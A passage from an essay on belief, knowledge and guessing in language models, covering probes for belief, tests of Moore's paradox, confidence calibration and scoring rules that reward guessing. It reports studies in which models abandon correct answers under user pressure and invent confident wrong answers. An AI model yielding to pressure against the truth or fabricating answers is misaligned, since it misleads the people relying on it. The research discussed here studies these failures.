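Tebben is right that standing behind an answer in public differs from believing it, even if he is wrong about knowledge. A company can take responsibility for its program's answer of 1603 without settling whether the program believes anything.

### Looking for a belief inside a language model

A printed almanac stores the answer 1603, but nobody thinks that an almanac has beliefs. A model that reliably answers 1603 must therefore do more than store the information to count as believing it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein ask when a pattern of activity inside a model's network should count as belief-like. Researchers can look for such patterns with a probe, a small program that takes the network's activity while it processes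 a sentence and sorts the sentence as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a pattern should meet: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the pattern should mostly match the facts on subjects the training text covers well. It should mark "Elizabeth I died in 1603" as true and "Elizabeth I died in 1558" as false. Occasional errors are acceptable, since people have false beliefs too. But accuracy is not enough by itself, because a pattern that only reflected how often a sentence appears in history books would also mark both sentences correctly.

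Coherence means that the results fit together. If the pattern marks "Elizabeth I died in 1603" as true, it should mark "Elizabeth I did not die in 1603" and "Elizabeth I died in 1604" as false, and "Elizabeth I died in 1603 or 1604" as true. If the pattern comes in degrees, the values for a sentence and its negation should add up to about 1.

Uniformity requires that the same pattern work for different subjects. If a researcher finds a pattern that separates true from false sentences about royal deaths but needs a new one for chemistry, she may have found how the model handles dates rather than how it represents truth.

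Finally, the model must use the pattern. Suppose the researcher alters the network's activity so that the pattern marks 1603 as false. If the model still answers 1603, the pattern plays no part in its answers. If the pattern is belief-like, the model's answer should change, and so should its answers to related questions, such as how old Elizabeth was when she died. An almanac fails this condition because nothing in it uses its entries. The system that picked a year at random also fails, because nothing in it favoured 1603 and it will almost certainly pick a different year if someone asks again.

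### Predicting decisions from one number

Another approach looks at the model's behaviour rather than its internals. According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether beliefs help to predict what language models do.

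They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. A model had to decide whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, judge whether a certain player was the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, or predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They used 16 separate prompts for each case, three to ask in different ways how probable something was and thirteen to ask for a decision that depended on that probability.

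Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number, z, lay behind all 16 answers in a case. It runs from 0 to 1 and represents the model's degree of belief, for example that the patient has kidney disease. For each decision they used the formula

logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z), where β is greater than 0.

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The formula makes the model more likely to act as z rises, and α and β together determine how high z must be before the model is more likely to act than not. The formula's simplicity matters because, with a complicated enough formula, a single number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would show nothing about belief.

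To test the formula, they estimated z in new cases from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. Weaker models were much less predictable. With the best models, asking for a probability alone gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

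The prompts also presented the same choice in different terms. For example, a bet might win two points if an event with probability z happens and lose one point if it doesn't. The expected gain is 2z − (1 − z), which is positive when z is more than one third. So a consistent agent that cares only about expected points will take the bet exactly when it would follow an instruction to act above a probability of one third. It will also act in the same cases if a missed diagnosis is twice as bad as a false alarm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came close to this ideal. Weaker models' choices changed with the wording, and these models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet.

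These results are good evidence that the actions of capable models are consistent with one another in the way a believer's would be, at least in decisions like these. But z is a degree of belief, like Lottie's confidence about her ticket, and the experiment did not test for outright belief. It also used questions that leave a model uncertain, unlike the question about Elizabeth. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

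It is also unclear what would have the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities depended on which reasoning came before them. If these probabilities are beliefs, they belong partly to a particular conversation and not only to the model's weights.

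### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

Both parts of the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining" could be true together, since it often rains without a given person believing it. Yet nobody can sensibly assert the sentence. This puzzle is called Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who drew attention to such sentences. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the speaker conveyed by asserting the first.

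We can use the paradox to tell an assertion from a guess. It is absurd to say "Elizabeth died in 1603, but I don't believe that she did." But Jean could write 1603 on his quiz sheet and sensibly add that he has no idea whether it is right, because filling in a blank doesn't present him as believing the answer.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' judgments reflect this link between assertion and belief. They built sentences from 200 propositions and asked 12 models whether it made sense for a character called Robin to say them. Overall, the models accepted sentences like Moore's less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences didn't generally make them more acceptable.

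The researchers then changed the situation so that Robin's teacher asks her to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds that she doesn't believe it. This makes sense because reading a sentence aloud is not asserting it. The models' acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they wrote out their reasoning first, and by 40 points when they did not. For ordinary sentences, the new setting changed acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. So the models were not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

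Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about what a speaker would say. They described Robin in 12 situations and had each model rate how likely she was to say each of four sentences. In another task, they gave the model one of the sentences and had it rate how likely each situation was. Someone who interprets a speaker by putting themselves in her place should give matching ratings in the two tasks, since a situation can explain a sentence only if a person in that situation might say it.

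As speakers, most of the models followed the rule that people should assert only what they believe. In one situation, for example, Robin has good evidence that something is true but believes the opposite, like a visitor who has read the safety reports on a glass walkway and still believes it is unsafe. Nearly all the models expected her to say what she believed. As listeners, however, many of them treated this situation as a likely source of a sentence like Moore's, even though they would never have produced one there as speakers. Such mismatches became more common when the models wrote out their reasoning.

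Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. Some models named Moore in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning, which supports this conclusion. However, written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Either way, the questions were all about Robin, and a model can correctly describe what Robin's assertion commits her to even if its own answer of 1603 expresses no belief.

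### Answers under contradiction

Someone who believes that Elizabeth died in 1603 will normally say so whatever the wording of the question, and won't switch to 1601 just because a stranger insists on it. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested models for this kind of stability. They put 1,500 factual questions to eight small models and kept a question for a given model only if that model answered both the original wording and a paraphrase correctly. Between 1.5 and 20.9 percent of the questions passed, depending on the model. The models then received user messages that contradicted the right answer, confidently proposed a plausible false one, repeated it, and finally appealed to authority.

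The models adopted the false answer in 52 to 96 percent of these cases. Larger models did so less often in the Qwen 3.5 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3.2 family. On the 78 questions that all three sizes of Qwen 3.5 had passed, the version with 9 billion weights adopted the false answer 45 percentage points less often than the one with 2 billion. When the researchers contradicted three of the models in 12 other ways, those models adopted it 13 to 29 points less often on average.

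Models that gave in had not always lost the right answer. After giving in, the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 answered only 8 percent of the questions correctly in the same conversation, but 89 percent in a new one. The final questions had different wordings, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison with the same final question each time. The model was right in 16 of 46 cases when the whole argument remained in the conversation, and in 42 of 46 when only the original question and a neutral reply came before. Other models showed no reliable difference. Six larger models, tested separately, returned to the right answer within the same conversation in 79 of the 87 cases in which they had given in.

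The small Llama model is in a position similar to Kate's. It can still produce the right answer but tends not to under pressure. On the capacity-tendency account, this looks more like having knowledge without clearly having belief than like having neither. The parallel is imperfect because Kate writes the right year despite her panic, whereas the model gives a wrong answer. These models are also small and far behind the best of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the best models would give in to pressure.

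Making answers more stable can do harm when the user is right. Dutta and colleagues tested a safeguard on two of the models. Whenever an answer changed during a conversation, the safeguard asked the question again in two wordings, without the earlier conversation, and accepted the result only if both answers agreed. Persistent false answers fell from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of questions, where the user's correction was true, right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the new questions left out the user's evidence along with the pressure. In Brandom's sense, standing behind an answer includes being ready to withdraw it for good reason, which the safeguard prevented.

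## Why a lucky guess is not knowledge

A person can believe something true through nothing but luck. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William tosses a coin and, for no good reason, feels sure that it will come up tails. It does, so his belief was true, but he did not know how the coin would land. Philosophers often use cases like this to show that knowledge takes more than true belief. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

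1. A lucky guess can be a true belief.
2. A lucky guess is not knowledge.
3. Therefore, knowledge requires more than true belief.

The conclusion follows because, if every true belief were knowledge, a lucky guess that was a true belief would be knowledge too. Anyone who thinks true belief is enough for knowledge must therefore reject one of the premises. Each premise has critics, and whether they are right depends partly on what a guess is.

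### Guessing well

At the start of a cricket match, one captain tosses a coin and the other calls "heads" or "tails". The philosopher David Stove considered this a paradigm of guessing. The captain who calls is normally not inclined to believe that the coin will land that way. But most guessers have some relevant information. A pupil who has to give the year of Elizabeth I's death may remember that it was soon after 1600, and people who bet on horses usually have some idea of the odds.

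In *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (2022), Holguín argues that to think something, in the everyday sense, is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets. A holds 48, and 52 other people hold one each. If someone asks who you think will win, "A" is a reasonable answer, even though A will probably lose. It would still be reasonable if A held 10 tickets out of 1,000 and 990 other people held one each, which would give A only a 1 percent chance. Holguín concludes that a person can reasonably think something no matter how improbable it is.

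In Holguín's view, a guess is unreasonable when you pass over a better answer. If four horses have 35, 30, 20 and 15 percent chances of winning, you can reasonably think that the first will win, think only that the first or second will win, or have no opinion. But it would be odd to have no view about the first horse in particular and still think that the first or third will win, because the second has a better chance than the third.

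Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, explain such patterns as a trade-off between two aims. Guessers want their answer to be true, which favours vague answers, but they also want it to narrow down the possibilities, which favours specific ones. Dorst and Mandelkern measure how informative an answer is by the share of the possible complete answers that it rules out. If p is the answer, they write this share as Q<sub>p</sub>. A false guess is worth nothing, and a true one is worth J raised to the power Q<sub>p</sub>, where J is a number, at least 1, that represents how much the guesser values being informative. The expected value of guessing p is therefore

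P(p) · J<sup>Q<sub>p</sub></sup>,

where P(p) is the probability that p is true. A guess is reasonable if, for some value of J, no other answer has a higher expected value.

Suppose the pupil has narrowed the year of Elizabeth's death down to four. She is 40 percent confident that it was 1603, 30 percent that it was 1602, 20 percent that it was 1601 and 10 percent that it was 1604. The answer "1603" rules out three of the four years. If J is 16, its expected value is 0.4 × 16<sup>3/4</sup>, which is 0.4 × 8, or 3.2. The answer "1602 or 1603" is more likely to be true but rules out only half the years, so its expected value is 0.7 × 16<sup>1/2</sup>, which is 0.7 × 4, or 2.8.

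| Answer | Chance of being true | Share ruled out | J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 4 | J = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1603 | 0.4 | 3/4 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 3.20 |
| 1602 or 1603 | 0.7 | 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 1601, 1602 or 1603 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| One of the four | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the pupil cares only about not being wrong, J is 1 and her best answer is to name all four years. As J rises, her best answer shrinks to three years, then two, then one. "1601 or 1603" is never the best answer, because it rules out as many years as "1602 or 1603" and is less likely to be true. On a quiz sheet with room for only one year, her best guess is 1603, although she thinks it is probably wrong. Her best guess also depends on the question, so if the teacher asks whether Elizabeth died in 1603, she should guess no.

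The two theories disagree about ties. One of the four systems that gave the year of Elizabeth's death drew 1603 at random from 200 equally likely years. Dorst and Mandelkern would allow a person with no better information to guess 1603, just as they allow the captain to call heads. Holguín would say that such a person can't reasonably think she died in 1603, because 1604 is just as probable, and can reasonably think only that she died between 1501 and 1700.

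Holguín also suspects that thinking and believing are the same thing, since nobody would say that they think it is raining but don't believe it. If so, the pupil believes that Elizabeth died in 1603, and the first premise is true, but her belief is weak. *Thinking and being sure* (Goodman and Holguín 2022) distinguishes what people merely think, such as that it will rain sometime this month, from what they are sure of, such as their own names. *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević 2025) makes the theory more demanding by requiring a believed answer to be more probable than its equally specific rivals by some set factor. With a factor of 1.2, the pupil still believes that it was 1603, but with a factor of 1.5 she does not. She isn't sure in either case, and the justified-true-belief schema requires outright belief. She may fail to know the date simply because she isn't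 sure enough, and then her guess gives us no reason to add a third condition.

### A guess that someone firmly believes

In two articles, published in 1991 and 1992, Crispin Sartwell used this gap to defend the view that knowledge is merely true belief. He answers the first premise by denying that guesses are beliefs. He thinks that a belief has to fit into a web of other beliefs, involve serious commitment and bring some further knowledge with it. Neither the captain's call nor the pupil's answer meets this standard, so Sartwell can agree that neither person knows, without adding a condition to true belief.

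To answer him, we need a guess that someone firmly believes. Suppose Owen has never learned the year Elizabeth died. A quiz offers him the years from 1601 to 1604, and he picks 1603 because he has to pick something. On the way home he decides that his first pick is always right, and by bedtime he is certain of the date. He knows that Elizabeth was born on 7 September 1533 and died in March, so he works out that she died at 69. He corrects the date in his sister's essay without looking it up. Owen's belief is true, he is committed to it, and it fits with other things he knows, but he has learned nothing about Elizabeth's death since he guessed.

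Sartwell could say that Owen is no longer guessing. In one sense that is right, because Owen now regards the question as settled. But the argument still holds, because his belief is true and its grounds are no better than those of a guess.

It would be odd to say instead that Owen knows the date. He didn't know it when he handed in the quiz, so he would have come to know it by bedtime just by becoming more sure of his guess. It would be just as odd to say that a classmate who picked 1604, and grew just as sure of it, differs from Owen only because the classmate doesn't know the date.

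Sartwell argues that Owen seems not to know because we normally test a claim to knowledge by asking how the person knows, and Owen has no good answer. On this view, justification is only a criterion, a way to tell whether a belief is true, much as biting a coin was once a way to tell whether it was gold. But we don't need that test in Owen's case, because we already know that he is right about 1603, and it still seems wrong to say that he knew.

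Aikin (2010), in *‘Knowledge is True Belief’ Rebutted*, uses a similar case. Carl loves the number three and bets his house on it at Keno, a lottery-like casino game, fully believing that it will win, and it does. If Carl says he knew it would, the dealer will probably let the remark pass, because the payout depends only on the number and arguing would be awkward. Carl's wife would want more than a win before she agreed that he knew. Aikin concludes that people sometimes let a false claim to knowledge stand because it is convenient.

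Aikin gives the same explanation of several cases that Sartwell offers as knowledge without justification. In one, a parent keeps believing that a son accused of murder is innocent despite mounting evidence against him, and the son is in fact innocent. Sympathetic friends may say that the parent knew, but a jury would want to hear the parent's reasons. In another case, someone struggling with a mathematical problem suddenly sees the solution but can't yet prove it. Aikin agrees that she knows the solution, but he credits her training, which makes her insight very different from a toddler's lucky answer.

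Sartwell's other argument is a dilemma. If justification is valuable only as a means to true belief, then it helps people to reach or recognise knowledge but is not part of it. If justification is valuable in itself, then inquiry has two goals, truth and justification, which can conflict, and Sartwell thinks this would make knowledge an incoherent notion. Aikin successfully answers the second half by pointing out that a good sport has to play well and play by the rules. A player can sometimes do better by bending the rules, but this makes being a good sport difficult, not incoherent. The first half is also open to objection, because a means to an end can also be part of a larger achievement. Training, for example, is a means to finishing a marathon, but reaching the finish line by taxi does not count as finishing one.

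William Lycan objected that Sartwell's view is immodest, because people who accept it must think they know everything they notice they believe, including controversial claims in philosophy. Lycan presented this as a refutation, but Aikin shows that the premises of Lycan's proof contradict one another even without the assumption that Sartwell's view is true, so the proof can't show that the view is false. Aikin still thinks that nobody can accept the view and remain modest, and counts this against it. This objection is weaker than the case of Owen, since a claim may be true even if believing it makes people arrogant.

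The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few epistemologists accept Sartwell's view, but few have developed arguments against it. They usually just object that it would make every confident, lucky guess knowledge, and the encyclopedia raises the question of how far we should trust intuitions like this. Owen's case relies on one too, but it also shows that Sartwell would have to accept that a person can come to know a date by becoming surer of it for no reason.

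### Everyone who answers "Vienna"

Many philosophers state the second premise as if it were beyond doubt. Marshall Swain wrote in 1981, "Lucky guesses do not constitute factual knowledge," and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes others making the same point. Luck can help people gain knowledge, though. Cheyne imagines glancing out of a window in Invercargill, New Zealand, just as Moana walks past. If that was the only time he looked out and the only time she passed, he was lucky to find out that she was in town. But he saw her, so his belief was not true by accident. If he had read in his tea leaves that it was raining in a distant town, and it was, his belief would have been true by accident. The premise concerns only this second kind of luck. People can also be right by accident when they have good grounds, as in Gettier's cases, but Owen has no good grounds.

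A more serious challenge comes from the lightweight sense of "know", in which every pupil who answers "Vienna" knows the capital of Austria. Goldman and Olsson's *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (2009) calls this "weak knowledge" and equates it with mere true belief. In this sense Owen does know when Elizabeth died, so the second premise is false.

The argument survives if we read "knowledge" in the stronger sense throughout, but then we need some reason to think that people use that sense outside philosophy. The example of a surprise party provides one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if you are planning a party for Eugene and ask whether he knows about it, the answer can be yes merely because he believes that you are planning one. Suppose that Eugene believes this before every birthday, out of vanity, and this year he happens to be right. If you want to know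 whether the surprise is spoiled, you would naturally say that he knows. If you want to find out who told him, you would just as naturally say that he doesn't really know, because he thinks this every year. The facts about Eugene are the same in both conversations, but how he came by his belief matters only in the second.

A benchmark that counts right answers measures knowledge only in the lightweight sense. It may measure even less, because a lucky guess earns a mark even when the guesser doesn't believe the answer. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows 60 answers and guesses blindly at the other 40 will get about 10 of those right and score about 70, the same as someone who knows 70 answers and leaves the rest blank. Some examiners subtract marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing.

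Asking each question several times, as Calderon and colleagues did, removes most of this blind luck. But Owen would pass this test because he would say 1603 every time, and so would the system that added fifty years to 1553, as long as it repeated both mistakes. An answer can therefore be stable even when the answerer has no good grounds for it.

### Good coffee from a bad machine

If Owen's answer is true and he will keep giving it, it is not obvious why anyone should also want it to be knowledge. *Why Do We Value Knowledge* takes the large amount of philosophical work on the conditions for knowledge as a sign that people value knowledge more than mere true belief. In support, it quotes Sartwell himself, who holds that knowledge is the overall purpose of inquiry. But the amount of philosophical work may show only what philosophers value.

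Plato's answer in the *Meno* is that knowledge lasts because a person who has worked out why an opinion is true has tied it down. Owen's case shows that lasting is not enough. He keeps his opinion out of stubbornness, and he would have kept 1604 just as firmly if he had picked it. To count as knowledge, an opinion has to last for the right reasons. Someone who read the date in a reliable record has a reason to keep it when a classmate insists on 1601, and a reason to give it up if the record turns out to be a forgery.

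However, this advantage lies in the future. A traveller who needs to reach Larissa only once gains nothing from a belief that would also have lasted until the next trip. Similarly, if two cups of coffee taste equally good, neither is better because it came from a machine that usually makes good coffee. And if two people believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, it is hard to see why one belief should be better because it came from a reliable source. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, apparently because the goodness of the result swamps that of the process, as Reynolds suggests.

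*In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson 2009) discusses the swamping problem as an objection to reliabilism, here meaning the view that knowledge is true belief produced by a process that mostly yields truths. The problem also arises for anyone who thinks good reasons are valuable only because they tend to lead to the truth, since it is equally unclear what those reasons add to a belief that is already true.

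Goldman and Olsson reply that knowledge makes future true beliefs more likely. Suppose Owen's classmate Priya looked up the date in a reference book that is right 95 percent of the time, while Owen's first picks are right 25 percent of the time. Both are right about Elizabeth, but over the next 20 similar questions, we should expect Priya to get 19 right and Owen 5. Similarly, if a good machine made today's good cup of coffee, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too.

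Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues write in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem* that this solution depends on four empirical assumptions. Similar questions must come up again, the same method must still be available, the person must tend to keep using it, and it must work on the new questions too. These are reasonable assumptions about reference books and school quizzes. But critics object that Priya's later right answers come from the book, not from her belief about Elizabeth. Her belief is at most a sign that more true beliefs are on the way, which does not necessarily make the belief itself any better.

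Goldman and Olsson offer a second, independent solution, which is that people come to value for its own sake something they first valued as a means. For example, people may first have valued good motives because they usually lead to good actions, but now value them even when nothing good results. People could have come to value reliable ways of forming beliefs in the same way. This may explain why people value knowledge more than true belief, but it does not show whether they are right to.

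Others deny that there is any extra value to explain. Sartwell denies it because he thinks knowledge is just true belief. Jonathan Kvanvig, as Reynolds reports, thinks that we really value, or should value, understanding, and that we prize knowledge only because the two usually go together. Someone who understands why Elizabeth's death brought the Scottish king James to the English throne has something that neither Owen nor Priya gets from the date alone.

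The comparison with coffee also assumes we have already tasted both cups. Millar (2011) asks why inquiry should aim at knowledge rather than at some lesser state that still includes true belief. Part of the answer is that inquirers can't pick out the true answer in advance. If you don't yet know when Elizabeth died, you can only look for grounds that favour one year over the others, or guess. People who ask someone else are in the same position. The philosopher Edward Craig argued that people developed the concept of knowledge because they needed to pick out good informants.

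Craig's proposal gives a good reason to ask Priya rather than Owen. It doesn't show that her belief is better than his once we have established that both are true, and the objection about coffee may well be right about that. But people who ask a question usually can't yet tell whether the answer is true, so they have to judge it by its source.

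## Confidence, scoring and the decision to answer

People who can't check an answer can ask how sure the answerer is. Owen would say he was certain of 1603, which wouldn't help them. But some answerers' confidence closely matches how often they are right. If such an answerer is 99 percent sure that Elizabeth died in 1603, and she did, that may seem enough for knowledge.

### Well-calibrated guesses

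An answerer is well calibrated if the share of right answers at each level of confidence equals that confidence. Suppose a pupil answers 100 history questions. She gives 40 answers with a confidence of 0.9, and 32 of them, or 80 percent, are right. She gives the other 60 with a confidence of 0.6, and 36 of them, or 60 percent, are right. Her confidence is 0.1 too high in the first group and exactly right in the second. Researchers often average these gaps, weighted by the size of each group, and call the result the expected calibration error. Hers is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0, or 0.04.

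If she had given all 100 answers with a confidence of 0.68, her calibration would have been perfect, because she got 68 right. But her confidence would not have helped tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Even the system that picks one of 200 years at random would be perfectly calibrated if it gave each pick a confidence of 0.005.

A model's calibration can also improve without the model learning anything. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) divided the raw scores behind the probabilities of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by 4.1, a number they had chosen using 1,000 separate questions. This made the probabilities less extreme and brought the expected calibration error to 0.046, without changing which answer the model favoured for any question.

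### The lottery ticket

High confidence does not seem to be enough either. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. Before the draw, a ticket holder is 99.9999 percent confident that her ticket will lose, which is exactly its chance of losing, and it loses. Most philosophers would still say that she didn't know it would lose.

This is puzzling because people seem to know things that are less probable than a lottery ticket losing. Suppose a newspaper prints the wrong winning number once in 10,000 draws. Someone who reads the right number there would ordinarily count as knowing which ticket won, although the report had only a 99.99 percent chance of being right. So low confidence alone can't explain why the ticket holder doesn't seem to know that her ticket lost.

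One explanation is that she has the same grounds for thinking that any other ticket will lose. If those grounds were good enough for knowledge, she could know of each of the 999,999 losing tickets that it would lose, and work out the winner by elimination. But this assumes that people can always combine separate pieces of knowledge into one larger piece, which is doubtful because small risks add up. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) imagine a gala with 98 guests, each with an independent 99 percent chance of coming. The chance that all will come is only 37 percent. The host may know of each guest that they will come without knowing that all of them will.

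Other explanations concern the link between the grounds and the fact. If her ticket had been the winner, the holder would have had the same grounds for thinking it would lose, so her belief fails the condition called sensitivity. The newspaper, however, would probably have printed a different number if a different ticket had won. Another proposal is that her belief lacks safety, which roughly means that it could easily have been false. Only the draw had to go differently, whereas a misprint requires an error at the newspaper. These explanations fit the contrast with the newspaper better than the first does, because they do not depend on how small the risk is.

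Holguín disagrees with the usual verdict and, according to Mandelkern and Dorst, thinks that knowledge is often very weak. In one of their examples, Miriam has bought one of 2,000 lottery tickets, and Lucy tells her, "You're not going to win the lottery!" On Holguín's view, Lucy can know this. But suppose Claire holds 500 of the tickets and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. On the same view, someone who says that Claire will win can know it with a confidence of only 25 percent, presumably as long as she does win. This makes the view much harder to accept. If 25 percent can be enough for knowledge, while on the usual view 99.9999 percent may not be, no particular level of confidence separates knowing from guessing.

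### In a position to know, in a position to guess

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines being in a position to know something and being in a position to guess it correctly. Let *o* be everything an answerer observes, and *Y* what they are asked about, such as the year of Elizabeth's death.

- *Y* is knowable if, for every *o* that has some chance of occurring, there is one value *y* for which P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) = 1.
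- *Y* is guessable if, for every such *o*, one value *y* is more probable than any other, and P(*o* and *Y* ≠ *y*) = 0.

Friedl and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent, although the second looks weaker because it requires a most likely value rather than a certain one. If *Y* is guessable, the probability of observing *o* while *y* is false is zero. Dividing by the probability of *o*, which is more than zero, shows that *y* has a probability of 1 once the answerer has observed *o*, so *Y* is knowable. Conversely, if *y* has a probability of 1 given *o*, it is more probable than any other value and has no chance of being false, so *Y* is guessable.

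The two definitions therefore differ only in wording, because being in a position to guess correctly here means having a best guess with no chance of being false. The lottery ticket holder meets neither definition, because "It will lose" is by far the most likely answer but still has a one-in-a-million chance of being false. A weaker definition, which required only that the most likely answer be true, would count the ticket holder as able to guess correctly but not to know.

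Both definitions concern the answerer's situation, not how the answerer interprets it. In one of the paper's examples, a football referee's linesmen always report correctly, but he thinks they have been bribed and overrules them. He is in a position to know whether a player was offside and still gets it wrong.

Requiring a probability of 1 is too strict for ordinary knowledge. There is a tiny chance that the records of Elizabeth's death are mistaken, so by this standard nobody today can know when she died. Brandom, by contrast, holds that people can know things on grounds that do not guarantee their truth.

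### Saying only what you know

Someone with only a good guess still has to decide whether to say it. Williamson's rule is that people should assert only what they know. This would explain why people can usually respond to an assertion with "How do you know?", which presupposes that the speaker knows. It would also explain why "Elizabeth died in 1603, but I don't know that she did" sounds wrong, as Moore's sentences about belief do.

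Mandelkern and Dorst argue that assertion requires only belief, in its weak everyday sense. In one example, Liam thinks there is a 55 percent chance that his friend John will bring Indian food for dinner, 25 percent for Chinese, 15 percent for Thai and 5 percent for Italian. If someone asks what John will bring, Liam can properly say "He'll bring Indian." Listeners can conclude that he thinks so, but not that he is certain. If Liam had first said he didn't know, then given this answer when pressed for an opinion, it would make no sense to ask him how he knew.

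They also describe a game show contestant who has to say when the Seven Years' War started. She says she knows only that it was in the 1700s. The host tells her to guess, and she says, "The war started in 1760." The war started in 1756, but she did what the host asked, even though everyone knew she didn't know.

Defenders of Williamson's rule can reply that this was a guess and not an assertion. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that this reply needs a way to tell the two apart without assuming that assertions require knowledge. They also point out that even predictions and guesses sound wrong with "but I don't know" added, so these seem to belong with assertions. This is less clear for the game show, where most contestants would just say "1760" and, like Jean, could sensibly admit to guessing.

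Both sides can accept that an unhedged guess misleads people who expect knowledge, though not the game show's host, who expects a guess. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who has been injured and asks a friend how long they have to file a claim. A friend who has only watched a lot of lawyer shows should say "I don't know", but one who has just filed a claim in the same court might reasonably answer. A language model may give the same confident answer whether it resembles the first friend or the second.

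### Why marking only right answers rewards guessing

Most exams and benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If *c* is the probability that your answer is right, you score *c* points on average by answering and none by leaving a blank. So answering raises your expected score whenever you have any chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps to explain why language models make things up. A model that guesses when it is unsure will score higher on most benchmarks than an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure, so training models to do well on these benchmarks encourages guessing. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

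"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a general pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the paper's analysis predicts that a model with only this training will give false answers about at least 20 percent of birthdays. A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but ordinary marking gives it no credit for that.

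Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is then

*c* − (1 − *c*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

Since 1 − *t* is positive, the expected score is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. Someone who is 90 percent confident can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6 points, and should answer. Someone who is 60 percent confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, and should not. At exactly 75 percent, answering and not answering are both worth 0. The paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would make the threshold two thirds.

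The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Lose 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Lose 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Lose 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A pupil who is 40 percent confident that Elizabeth died in 1603 should write it down if there is no penalty for a wrong answer, and leave the question blank in the other three cases.

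But a penalty that discourages people from giving answers they doubt does not restrict them to answers they know. With *t* at 0.9999, a wrong answer loses 9,999 points, and our lottery player should still answer that her ticket will lose, because her expected score is 0.99. Owen would answer at any threshold, because penalties have no effect on someone who is certain, even for bad reasons.

### How models decide whether to answer

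Under this kind of marking, a model can score worse than if it had answered nothing. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, gave the model Qwen3-14B 2,000 TriviaQA quiz questions and told it how confident it had to be to answer. A right answer earned 1 − *t* and a wrong one lost *t*, which gives the same threshold as before. Across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the model answered 79.4 percent of the questions and got 42.9 percent of those answers wrong. Its average score was −0.14, whereas answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 0.

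This could mean that models have no useful sense of how likely they are to be right, or that they have one and don't use it. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that some models do use one. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four options each and recorded its confidence in each choice. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option for not answering, and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The model declined 56.6 percent of the time. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of whether it would decline than the question's difficulty was. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77 percent.

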